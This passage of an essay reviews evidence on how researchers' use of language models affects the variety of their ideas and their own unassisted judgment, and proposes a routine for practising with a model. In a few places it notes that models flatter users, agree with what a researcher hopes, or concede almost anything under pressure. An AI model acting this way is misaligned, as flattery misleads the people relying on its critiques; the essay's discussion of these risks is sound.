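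Researchers with few colleagues to consult may be the most exposed to a model's influence, because they have fewer other opinions to compare with the model's. When Wang and colleagues emailed authors comments on their recent papers, those authors used language models about 5% more over the following year than the control group did. The effect was largest among researchers outside the networks where most feedback circulates.

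The closest thing to field-wide evidence concerns grant applications. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study of proposals that two large American universities sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that NIH proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding and tended to resemble work the agency had already funded. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* reports no link between signs of AI-assisted writing and funding at the NSF.

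The study measured variety as distance from earlier grants, and applicants mostly used the software for drafting. The study is also observational, so the pattern may have arisen because cautious researchers with conventional projects were quicker to use AI for writing. A model that rewrites a proposal could also make its wording more conventional without changing the experiment. But if applicants learn that familiar-sounding proposals win grants, they have a reason to use these tools whether or not the tools improve their ideas.

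### Converging on standards

All these studies measure how similar ideas are. Taste, meaning the standards by which people judge ideas, could converge independently. Ten researchers could work on ten unrelated problems yet all learn to prefer whatever sounds most important, which is roughly how the models in TASTE reached their verdicts. Or all ten could choose probe projects because probes take little compute to train, while disagreeing about what makes a probe project good.

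Convergence of taste would probably do more lasting damage than convergence on projects. Ten people who pick the same project this year can pick different ones next year, but if they share the same standards, they will turn down the same unusual ideas for years, in their own work and in the papers they review, even after they stop asking the model. Some forms of practice, such as learning to predict a model's verdicts, would make convergence of taste more likely.

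No published study seems to show whether researchers who use models come to judge ideas by more similar standards. Such a change would be hard to detect, partly because individual ratings are noisy. In Zhang, Wang and Chen's *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, along with a changing set of AI-generated ideas. The two ratings agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that her opinion had changed.

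However, the importance the group placed on originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues estimated this by fitting overall scores to scores on eight separate criteria:

$$\text{overall score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_8 x_8$$

where $x_1$ to $x_8$ are the scores on the criteria and each $\beta$ from 1 to 8 is a weight. These weights are a reasonable measure of taste. A study of convergence could estimate them separately for each researcher and check whether they moved closer together after months with the same assistant. Zhang and colleagues estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so individuals could have grown more alike without changing the result. Their participants also read AI-generated ideas without getting a model's opinion of them. And each participant rated only seven ideas per round, which is too few to estimate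 eight weights for one person.

An experiment by Just (2025), *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, comes closer. It assigns people to discuss an idea with a chatbot that is supportive, critical, balanced or given no special role, and most of them rate the idea before and after the conversation. The registered plan is to collect about 800 evaluations from people who work in the relevant field and 150 from business students, with convergence of their evaluations as a main outcome. The registry entry has no results.

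Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because each person evaluates only one idea. If all participants move their scores for that idea towards 6, they might have adopted the chatbot's standards or come to understand the idea better. The plan also measures the quality of an evaluation partly by how close it is to the group average. If that average comes from the participants' own scores, convergence alone could raise the measured quality.

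### Shared blind spots in a small field

A shared critic can do more damage than a shared source of suggestions, because a good idea may disappear without anyone noticing. Suppose an odd but valuable idea occurs to ten alignment researchers, and each asks a critic about it. The critics are wrong about ideas like this 70% of the time, and a researcher always drops an idea that her critic rejects. If the ten critics make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one researcher goes ahead is

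$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

If all ten ask the same model and all get the same answer, the chance is 30%. Each researcher's own critic is wrong 70% of the time in both cases, so only someone who looked at the whole group would see the difference.

In a large field, a researcher who never asked the model might still try an idea that it wrongly rejected. Alignment has fewer researchers, and for its most conceptual questions, there may be no experiment that could later show the idea was right. So a shared mistake could last longer in alignment than in a field where results regularly expose errors.

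But mentors and forums spread mistakes too. A newcomer picks up her mentor's side of old disputes, and a popular forum post can send dozens of people after the same question. If the alternative to asking a model is following the latest post, asking the model might even increase variety. Variety depends on how many sources of advice there are and how much they disagree. In TASTE, researchers working alone agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, while Fable 5 gave nearly the same answer each time. The researchers' disagreement is a problem for anyone building a benchmark, but it means that ten mentors would send ten students in different directions.

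Some agreement is also progress. If ten people learn from a model that negated sentences can break a truth probe, and all ten drop a design that ignores the problem, their plans become more alike and better. A count of distinct ideas can't distinguish this from the loss of ten good plans. An unusual idea is also not necessarily a neglected opportunity. In Zhong and colleagues' study, blind reviewers rated the models' proposals for expected success. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 54 out of 100, and those that matched none scored 47. This suggests that many unusual suggestions are unusual because they are weak, though reviewers may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

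It's less clear how far users can restore variety themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of answers, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, softening the wording did little. These results may be compatible, since asking for a different kind of answer is a bigger change than removing a hint.

Using several models helps only if their recommendations differ. In the earlier example, if five researchers consult one assistant and five consult another that recommends a different direction, the group covers about 5.2 directions instead of 4.6. If both assistants recommend the same direction, the figure stays at 4.6. Merging several models' answers into one could also remove the benefit, because everyone who does so might end up with the same compromise.

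Adding context should increase variety more, judging by how much an assigned topic helped in *IdeaTaste*. A researcher who gives the model her own notes and failed experiments should get advice that it wouldn't give to anyone else. But the model can also infer from those notes what she hopes is true, so some of the extra variety across the group could come from the model agreeing with what each researcher hopes.

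## Does relying on a model weaken the researcher's own judgment?

A researcher whose ideas stay different from everyone else's could still get worse at judging them without a model's help. Trattner's comparison would settle the question. It measures the difference between unassisted skill after practice with a model and unassisted skill after the same hours of practice without one. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for research judgment, so the evidence must come from other skills, mainly school mathematics and programming.

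It seems fairer to compare researchers with and without a model over equal hours than over equal numbers of plans, because their time is limited. Suppose a researcher gets through 30 plans in 20 hours with a model, but only 10 in the same time without one. She may learn less from each plan but more overall. If so, comparing equal numbers of plans would count against the model despite the overall gain. Experiments often give both groups the same tasks, so they can't detect a benefit from getting through more of them.

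Ordinary records of AI use don't settle the question either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it is much easier to see people using existing skills in these records than to see them forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use these tools.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024, later published in *PNAS*) reports a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then took an exam on very similar problems without notes or a computer.

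The classes differed only in what they used for practice. Some had their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third set had a version instructed to give hints but never the answer. Teachers had also given this version correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
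| Hints-only chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points. The hints-only chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores, so practice scores alone would have overstated how much either chatbot improved learning.

The plain chatbot could have done harm by teaching pupils wrong methods or by saving them from working anything out. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. These mistakes badly hurt practice scores, but there was little clear sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where the chatbot had been wrong. The researchers therefore think the main trouble was that pupils relied on it instead of working out answers themselves. If so, a more accurate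 chatbot might not help, because copying from it would be even more tempting.

The pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, although they had done worse. Those with the hints-only version thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. Alignment researchers who say that months of sparring have sharpened their judgment could be making the same mistake.

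The exam came at the end of the same session, so it doesn't show how much pupils remembered a month later. The hints-only result is also less reassuring for research than it looks, because its chatbot relied on teacher-checked answers, which nobody can supply for a new research plan. Even with those answers, pupils learned no more than they did from a textbook.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). They ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model had already been given the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems,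 this group got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The GPT-5 group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

That 17-point gap was probably too large. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could meet that threshold by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions therefore removed far more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%, and more skipping.

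The second experiment also asked people how they had used the chatbot:

| Main use of the chatbot | People | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| None | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no chatbot | 277 | 77% |

These results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers isn't. People who ignored the chatbot beat the control group by 12 points, although neither group had any help, most likely because more able or more determined people chose to ignore it. The same kind of selection could account for some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, even though their scores on the three easy problems beforehand were similar. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons aren't necessarily causal.

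The skipping might matter more for research than the wrong answers, because someone looking for the flaw in a plan has to keep going when the first few minutes turn up nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take. But their participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and some may just have been annoyed at losing the sidebar. A researcher about to spend three months on a project has much more reason to persist.

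### Six ways to use a coding assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 professional and freelance programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library, new to all of them, for running several operations at once. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

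Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and narrowest on reading code. The wide gap on debugging fits what happened during the tasks, where the typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with it ran into one.

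Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
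| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had code written, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The third row looks most like sparring done badly. A researcher who sends a plan to a model, fixes whatever flaws it lists and sends the plan back does roughly what those four programmers did, and they were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. But the group is tiny, and people who were already lost would naturally ask for more checks. These habits weren't randomly assigned, so the table can't show that changing habits would change anyone's score.

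The study does show that knowing people had access to an assistant isn't enough to tell what they practised. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so the extra time alone didn't help. The better-scoring groups all tried to understand the library.

Even so, the programmers who asked only about concepts did about as well as people with no assistance. The same was mostly true of careful users across all these experiments, so the results don't support the idea that sparring with a model builds skill faster than practising alone.

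### Tutors that did teach

Some experiments have found that people learn more with help from AI. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught Harvard physics students either in a class built around group problem-solving or at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* (2024) studied 274 people and found learning gains of 17% for those who received help written by ChatGPT, against about 2% for those who got no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from the gains from human tutors' hints.

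These results contradict Bastani and colleagues less than they seem to. Kestin's team designed the tutor around a particular lesson, gave it worked solutions and had it take students through the material a step at a time. They compared it with a class, not with the same hours of solitary practice. The other study compared using a model with getting no help, whereas the Turkish pupils without a chatbot in Bastani's study had a textbook and had just watched a teacher solve examples. People can easily do better with a model than with no help, but still worse than they would with a good textbook.

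Both studies also concerned subjects with known answers. The designer of a physics tutor knows what the student should learn and can arrange the questions to teach it. When a researcher asks a general-purpose assistant to attack her plan, nobody has arranged the questions to lead her to a known answer. Someone could perhaps build a tutor for the parts of research judgment that do have answers, such as spotting a missing control, but a tutor for choosing problems would have to teach somebody's opinion.

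Most of these experiments used models that are now old, but newer ones might not change the results much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, perhaps because course exercises rarely needed the stronger model. Research plans do need it, so the finding may not apply to them.

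### Experienced people at work

Students and people doing paid online tasks are still learning, or don't care very much. The best-known evidence about experts is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Clinics in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of patients before it was introduced and about 22% afterwards.

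This measures experienced doctors doing their real job without assistance, which makes it more relevant than a quiz in some ways. But it compares two periods, and no clinics were randomly assigned to go without the software, so the later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a fast visual skill that a doctor uses many times a day, and it might decay differently from the ability to see that an experiment can't answer its question.

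*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those who had more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. However, people can misjudge how hard they think, and the survey couldn't show whether their confidence or their level of critical thinking came first. Putting less thought into a task also doesn't mean that someone has become less able to think critically, since the task may just be an unimportant email.

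Interviews have the same weakness, but they can suggest what changes in practice. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning through documentation and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask anyone about syntax or which library to use. They still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture.

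Mentors are scarce in alignment, so juniors could benefit from taking routine questions to a model, which might free their time with a mentor to discuss whether the project is worth doing. But a junior who has never struggled with the routine questions might get less out of that time. The interviews can't show which effect is larger.

### Why Go players got better

The most encouraging evidence comes from board games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to score moves that professional players had made since 1950. The players' decisions improved after programs overtook the best humans in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, so the programs don't seem to have narrowed their play.

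Professionals play their tournament games without a program, so this evidence comes closer to testing unassisted judgment than most studies of AI at work. It has no comparison group, since every serious player could study with the new programs. Some of the improvement may also come from memorised openings. Still, a long record shows that expert decisions improved after players could learn from a program, the opposite of what happened to the endoscopists.

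In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four chess grandmasters directly, using concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. The grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions based on the same concepts. Four players is a very small sample. A move also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters were learning to predict the program.

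It makes sense to learn that in chess, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster. The TASTE results give no reason to say the same about current models' taste in alignment research.

Games also have a certain result. A player who tries a program's strange new move finds out within hours whether she won. If the move only looked good, she will lose with it and stop playing it. A researcher who adopts a model's objection to a whole line of work may never find out that the objection was wrong, because she won't do the work. A Go player also gets hundreds of games under the same rules, while each research project differs partly from the ones before it.

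Some alignment work has more of these advantages. When a model predicts the accuracy of a probe and the researcher runs the experiment a day later, the result shows whether either of them was wrong. *TasteVal* found that the newest models can match or beat good human researchers on well-scored tasks, so the model may also be a decent teacher. If any alignment work follows the pattern of Go, this kind will probably be the first.

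### Studies of people doing research

Two recent studies, both in ophthalmology, tested people on research itself. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior ophthalmologists had two weeks to complete a project on identifying cataracts automatically. Of the half who could use ChatGPT-3.5, 87.5% finished, compared with 25% of the others. In an unusual follow-up, after two weeks without the model, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project on their own.

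These doctors evidently weren't helpless without the model. But to show that ChatGPT had taught them anything, we would need to know how they would have done on the new project after two weeks of practice without it. Comparing the 41.2% with the control group's 25% doesn't settle this, because the 41.2% covers only people who had already succeeded once, and the projects were different. The study also measured whether participants finished a technical project, not whether they chose a good one. In a survey, 42.6% of participants said they feared repeating information without understanding it.

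*Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared research ideas about common eye diseases. Three researchers and three models each proposed ideas. In a third condition, researchers wrote their own ideas first and then improved them with a model of their choice. Fifteen experts scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. The researchers' ideas averaged 5.7 out of 10, the models' 5.9, and the ideas that researchers had improved with a model 6.7.

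The assisted condition resembles sparring, since the researcher starts with her own idea. But the improved ideas had received a second round of work, and a researcher who spent that time rethinking her idea alone might have made some of the same gain. When the researchers worked as a group, they scored 6.6 both with and without the model. Colleagues may already have raised the objections a model would have. And as Si and colleagues found in NLP, a high score for an untried idea doesn't reliably predict how the project turns out.

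The researchers did not then write another set of ideas without the model. If they had absorbed the model's improvements, their next unassisted ideas would have scored higher than 5.7, but those ideas might have scored lower if the researchers had learned to write a rough idea and let the model finish it. The score of 6.7 with help is consistent with both explanations. To begin to distinguish them, many more than three researchers would each need to write another five ideas without the model.

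### Is delegation safe for experts?

A common view is that experts can safely hand work to a model but novices can't. An expert has already had the practice, so she can recognise a bad objection, and she saves time on work that no longer teaches her much. A novice who hands over the same work misses the experience that would have made her an expert. She is also less able to notice what she has missed, or when a model is flattering her.

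The experiments support the claim about novices fairly well, at least for people who ask for answers, but the claim about experts is less certain. In Shen and Tamkin's study, more than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and average scores were lower with the assistant at every level of experience. Those programmers were experts in Python but beginners with Trio. Researchers are often in the same position. A theorist with ten years in decision theory is a novice when she starts a project on probes, and she may not adjust how she uses the model.

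If the endoscopy study's result is causal, it suggests that experts can also lose a skill. A doctor using AI might scan the screen less carefully, but an alignment researcher who asks a model for objections doesn't usually stop raising her own. Whether she stops probably depends more on time pressure than on expertise.

Others argue that researchers who use a model practise at least as much, but practise a different skill. A model can write 15 objections to a plan in a few minutes, and the researcher then has to judge whether each one is any good. A junior researcher might not get that many objections from a mentor in a month. If models make ideas easy to generate, then perhaps sorting ideas is the skill worth having, and sparring with a model gives researchers far more practice at it than working alone would.

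Evaluating a model's objections is plausibly good practice for a researcher. But practice builds skill when people learn whether they were right, and a researcher who rejects an objection usually doesn't find out. If she tends to dismiss objections that would take a lot of work to address, dismissing 15 a day may only strengthen the habit. Objections she can test within a week are much better practice.

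The other weakness is that recognising a flaw and finding one are different skills. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results hint at this. Programmers who had used the assistant trailed those who hadn't by the least on reading code, which they had been doing all along, and by the most on finding errors, which they had seldom needed to do with the assistant's help. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, and the groups were small. But if the pattern carries over, a researcher who spends a year sorting a model's objections would get better at sorting objections, and not much better at noticing those the model left out.

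### Is the skill worth keeping?

Perhaps the researcher doesn't need to find flaws herself. People stopped doing long division by hand when calculators became cheap, and few regret it. Losing a skill matters only if someone will need to use it without help. If models keep beating experts on tasks like *TasteVal*'s, training people for years to design such experiments could waste their time.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models and found that clinician and model together did not always beat the model alone. They consider the evidence preliminary and very uncertain. But if a researcher's corrections don't improve a model's conclusions, it's hard to argue that she should preserve her skill in order to make them.

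The usual reply is that someone has to judge the models' work. Shen and Tamkin say they studied debugging because people who supervise AI-written code have to be able to tell when it is wrong, and learning with an assistant may leave them less able to. The argument is stronger in alignment, because much of the field exists to find out whether AI systems can be trusted.

Liu and colleagues add that basic skills can be worth having because more advanced skills build on them. A calculator can do fractions, but a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. Likewise, a researcher might need to have debugged a few failed experiments herself before she can tell whether a model's summary of one makes sense, though no one knows how many.

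Both sides have a point, and which is right about a given skill may depend on whether the model's work can be checked without that skill. People trust calculators because anyone can check one against known answers. Similarly, tests can check much of the code a model writes, and experiments can check its predictions, so a researcher who lets those skills fade can still catch the model's mistakes. Nothing comparable can check a model's view that a definition of honesty is the right one, or that a safety case has no gaps. On such questions, the main check is human judgment, even though it isn't very good.

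Relying on a few experts while everyone else delegates may not work for long, because today's experts built their judgment before there were models to ask. If delegation is safe only for people who have already had that practice, junior researchers who skip it may each be making a reasonable choice for this year's project, but the field, which already has too few senior people, would have even fewer in ten years.

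## How can a researcher practise with a model and check that it helps?

A researcher who wants to practise her judgment as well as improve her plans has to judge each plan before the model does, and later find out whether she was right. The routine below is meant to ensure that she does both. It takes time, so it suits decisions that will commit her to weeks of work.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
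| 1. Write down a verdict and a probability before asking the model | Related evidence, mixed |
| 2. Show the model the idea without its author or the motive behind it | Author: related evidence. Motive: tested on a few proposals |
| 3. Ask about one attribute at a time, such as novelty or the likeliest cause of failure | Novelty: tested. Cause of failure: plausible |
| 4. When comparing two plans, swap their order and ask again | Tested |
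| 5. Accept or reject each objection in writing | Plausible |
| 6. Revise the plan and the probability | Related evidence |
| 7. Record what happened | Plausible |

"Tested" means that someone has tried the step on research proposals, "related evidence" means that someone has tried something similar on another task, and "plausible" means that only an argument supports the step. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the tests on proposals measured the model's verdicts, not the judgment of the person using the model.

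### Deciding before the model does

The first step comes from work on *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think when they make a decision, so that they don't just accept the first answer they see. Doctors use checklists for this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea with advice from an AI. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some people saw its suggestion at once, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

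When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used one of the three forcing designs. But forcing undid only part of the harm from bad advice. On the same questions, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with forcing, and 8% when they saw the suggestion at once. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

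Across all the questions, forcing barely changed accuracy (57% against 56%), presumably because people also rejected some good advice. A researcher should benefit more, because current models are right about research proposals not much more than half the time, which leaves less good advice for her to reject.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers probably enjoy it more than most people do, though perhaps less when they are tired.

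A more recent experiment used a task closer to judging a research plan. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

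| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot for the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who started without the model tended to do better when they had half an hour, but did worse when they had ten minutes. This reversal is statistically significant, although no two groups differed significantly when compared directly at 30 minutes. A researcher who needs an answer in ten minutes should probably ask the model right away, and start alone only when she has time to think.

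In the 30-minute condition, people who got the chatbot late didn't write better essays than people who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer until the chatbot became available, and then added an average of about two arguments for it. But nearly a third of the late group used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance, which a sycophantic model will supply. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, so Zhi and colleagues would have missed all of this if they had relied on a survey.

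### Asking for questions

Some assistants are designed to ask a question that leads the person to a flaw instead of stating it. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. They spotted flawed statements better when an AI turned the relevant information into a question than when it explained the flaw or gave no feedback. But the system in that experiment was always correct. A model that misidentifies the flaw can still ask a leading question about it, and the researcher may find the mistake harder to notice in a question than in a plain claim.

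The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first proposed a plan. Before accepting the AI's work, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would change if a key step were different, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both kinds may not have helped, and may even have done harm. In sparring, the plan is the researcher's own, so the result may not carry over, but "What does this plan take for granted?" is a quick question to try first.

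*Who Thinks First?* (2026) sets out much stricter rules for an assistant that helps people write essays. The assistant must not ask whether the writer has considered an issue she hasn't mentioned, or judge whether her argument is strong. Rules like these could help a researcher work out her own verdict in step 1. But an assistant that followed them afterwards would be useless as a sparring partner, because it could never raise an objection that was new to her.

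The more important question is whether people keep any skill after they stop using the assistant. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners whose tutor asked them questions about their mistakes scored 9 points higher on a later test without the tutor than learners who had received only explanations. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the advantage did not extend beyond the material they had practised. If research judgment works the same way, a year of answering questions about missing controls would make a researcher better at spotting them but would do little for the rest of their judgment.

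Explanations can also build skill if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had a system predict what a person would probably choose and explain how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the system's choice. A researcher can imitate this method by asking the model for its verdict and then for its answer to someone who holds the opposite view. She doesn't have to reveal her own view, so the model has less chance to flatter her by agreeing with it.

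### Why people avoid the harder designs

People often dislike the designs that make them think. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Users also found the forcing designs more complex, although the difference in how much they wanted to use them was small and not significant. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions worked better.

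*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared an assistant that asked teachers questions with one that gave them written advice. Only 39% of the teachers preferred the version they thought had taught them more. Many preferred the written advice but thought they had learned more from the questions. "I just want it to give me the solution," one said. The extra time is a reasonable objection to questions. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise their work when the assistant asked questions as when it showed them what to change.

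A researcher therefore can't judge whether the routine is working by how tedious it feels. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes systems that withhold further help until users have contributed their own thoughts, which some users found restrictive. An ordinary chatbot doesn't withhold help in this way, so a researcher using one will probably skip step 1 when she is busy. Writing the verdict in a document shared with a colleague might make this less likely.

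### What to show and what to ask

Steps 2 and 3 are based on earlier findings that models criticise a stranger's work more freely than the user's, favour whichever plan best fits the stated question, and can identify an idea as unoriginal without this affecting their overall verdict. For the novelty question, Baig and colleagues asked which of two ideas was newer relative to the existing safety literature, explicitly including forum posts and laboratory blogs as well as papers. A researcher should turn on web search and ask the model to name the earlier work so that she can read it.

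In TASTE, some models' answers shifted even when the two plans stayed in the same order. A researcher who asks only once in each order could therefore mistake ordinary inconsistency for position bias. Asking twice in each order and averaging the four answers is safer. If the answers are scattered on both sides of 50%, the model's comparison is too unstable for her to use.

Step 5 borrows from adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree work together to settle the matter. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a template for applying this to theories, where there may be no experiment to run. The collaboration ends when the critic concedes that the objections didn't force any fundamental revision, or the theory's advocate concedes that she needs new ideas to answer them. A model will concede almost anything under pressure, so its concession is weak evidence,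 and the researcher has to judge the objections herself. For each one, she writes a line saying whether she accepts it and why. Months later she can check which of the objections she dismissed turned out to be right, which she would otherwise rarely find out.

A researcher may reject good objections just because they take a lot of effort to check. In five studies that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. It may therefore help to ask the model for the easiest test that could show its objection is wrong.

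### The probe, scored

This example applies the routine to the Polish probe, with invented details. The researcher decides that the experiment is worth running and gives a probability of 0.8 that the probe will transfer. She counts it as transferring if its accuracy in Polish is within five percentage points of its accuracy in English, on a fixed set of sentences, half of which are negated. She then gives the model the plan, leaving out her name, her probability and her hope of showing that truth probes work in every language. She skips the swap because she has no rival plan.

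She asks the model for the most likely cause of failure. It answers that Polish often uses several negative words where English uses one, so a probe trained on English might misclassify such sentences. "Nobody knows anything", for example, is literally "nobody nothing not knows" in Polish. She accepts this objection but rejects the model's other one, that the translations may be poor, because a Polish colleague has checked a sample. She lowers her probability to 0.6 and decides to report negated sentences separately. She keeps the same definition of success so that both her probabilities refer to the same event.

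The probe does not transfer. The *Brier score* measures how far off a forecast was:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - \text{outcome})^2$$

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Her first forecast scores $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ and her revised one scores $(0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$. The revision improved her score, although both scores are worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%.

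This one case proves nothing about the model, because any objection that lowered her confidence, even a silly one, would have improved her score. If the probe had transferred, the same revision would have worsened her score from 0.04 to 0.16. A model that objects to everything will seem helpful whenever a project fails. Her separate results for negated sentences might even show that the objection was wrong, since a 12-point drop in accuracy on both plain and negated sentences would mean that negation wasn't the problem.

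The revision improves her score on average only if the true chance of success is below 0.7, halfway between her two forecasts. If the true chance is 0.6, a revision like this one gains 0.28 in 40% of cases and loses 0.12 in the other 60%, an average gain of 0.04. Because individual results vary so much, she would need about 90 such cases to distinguish an average gain of that size from chance.

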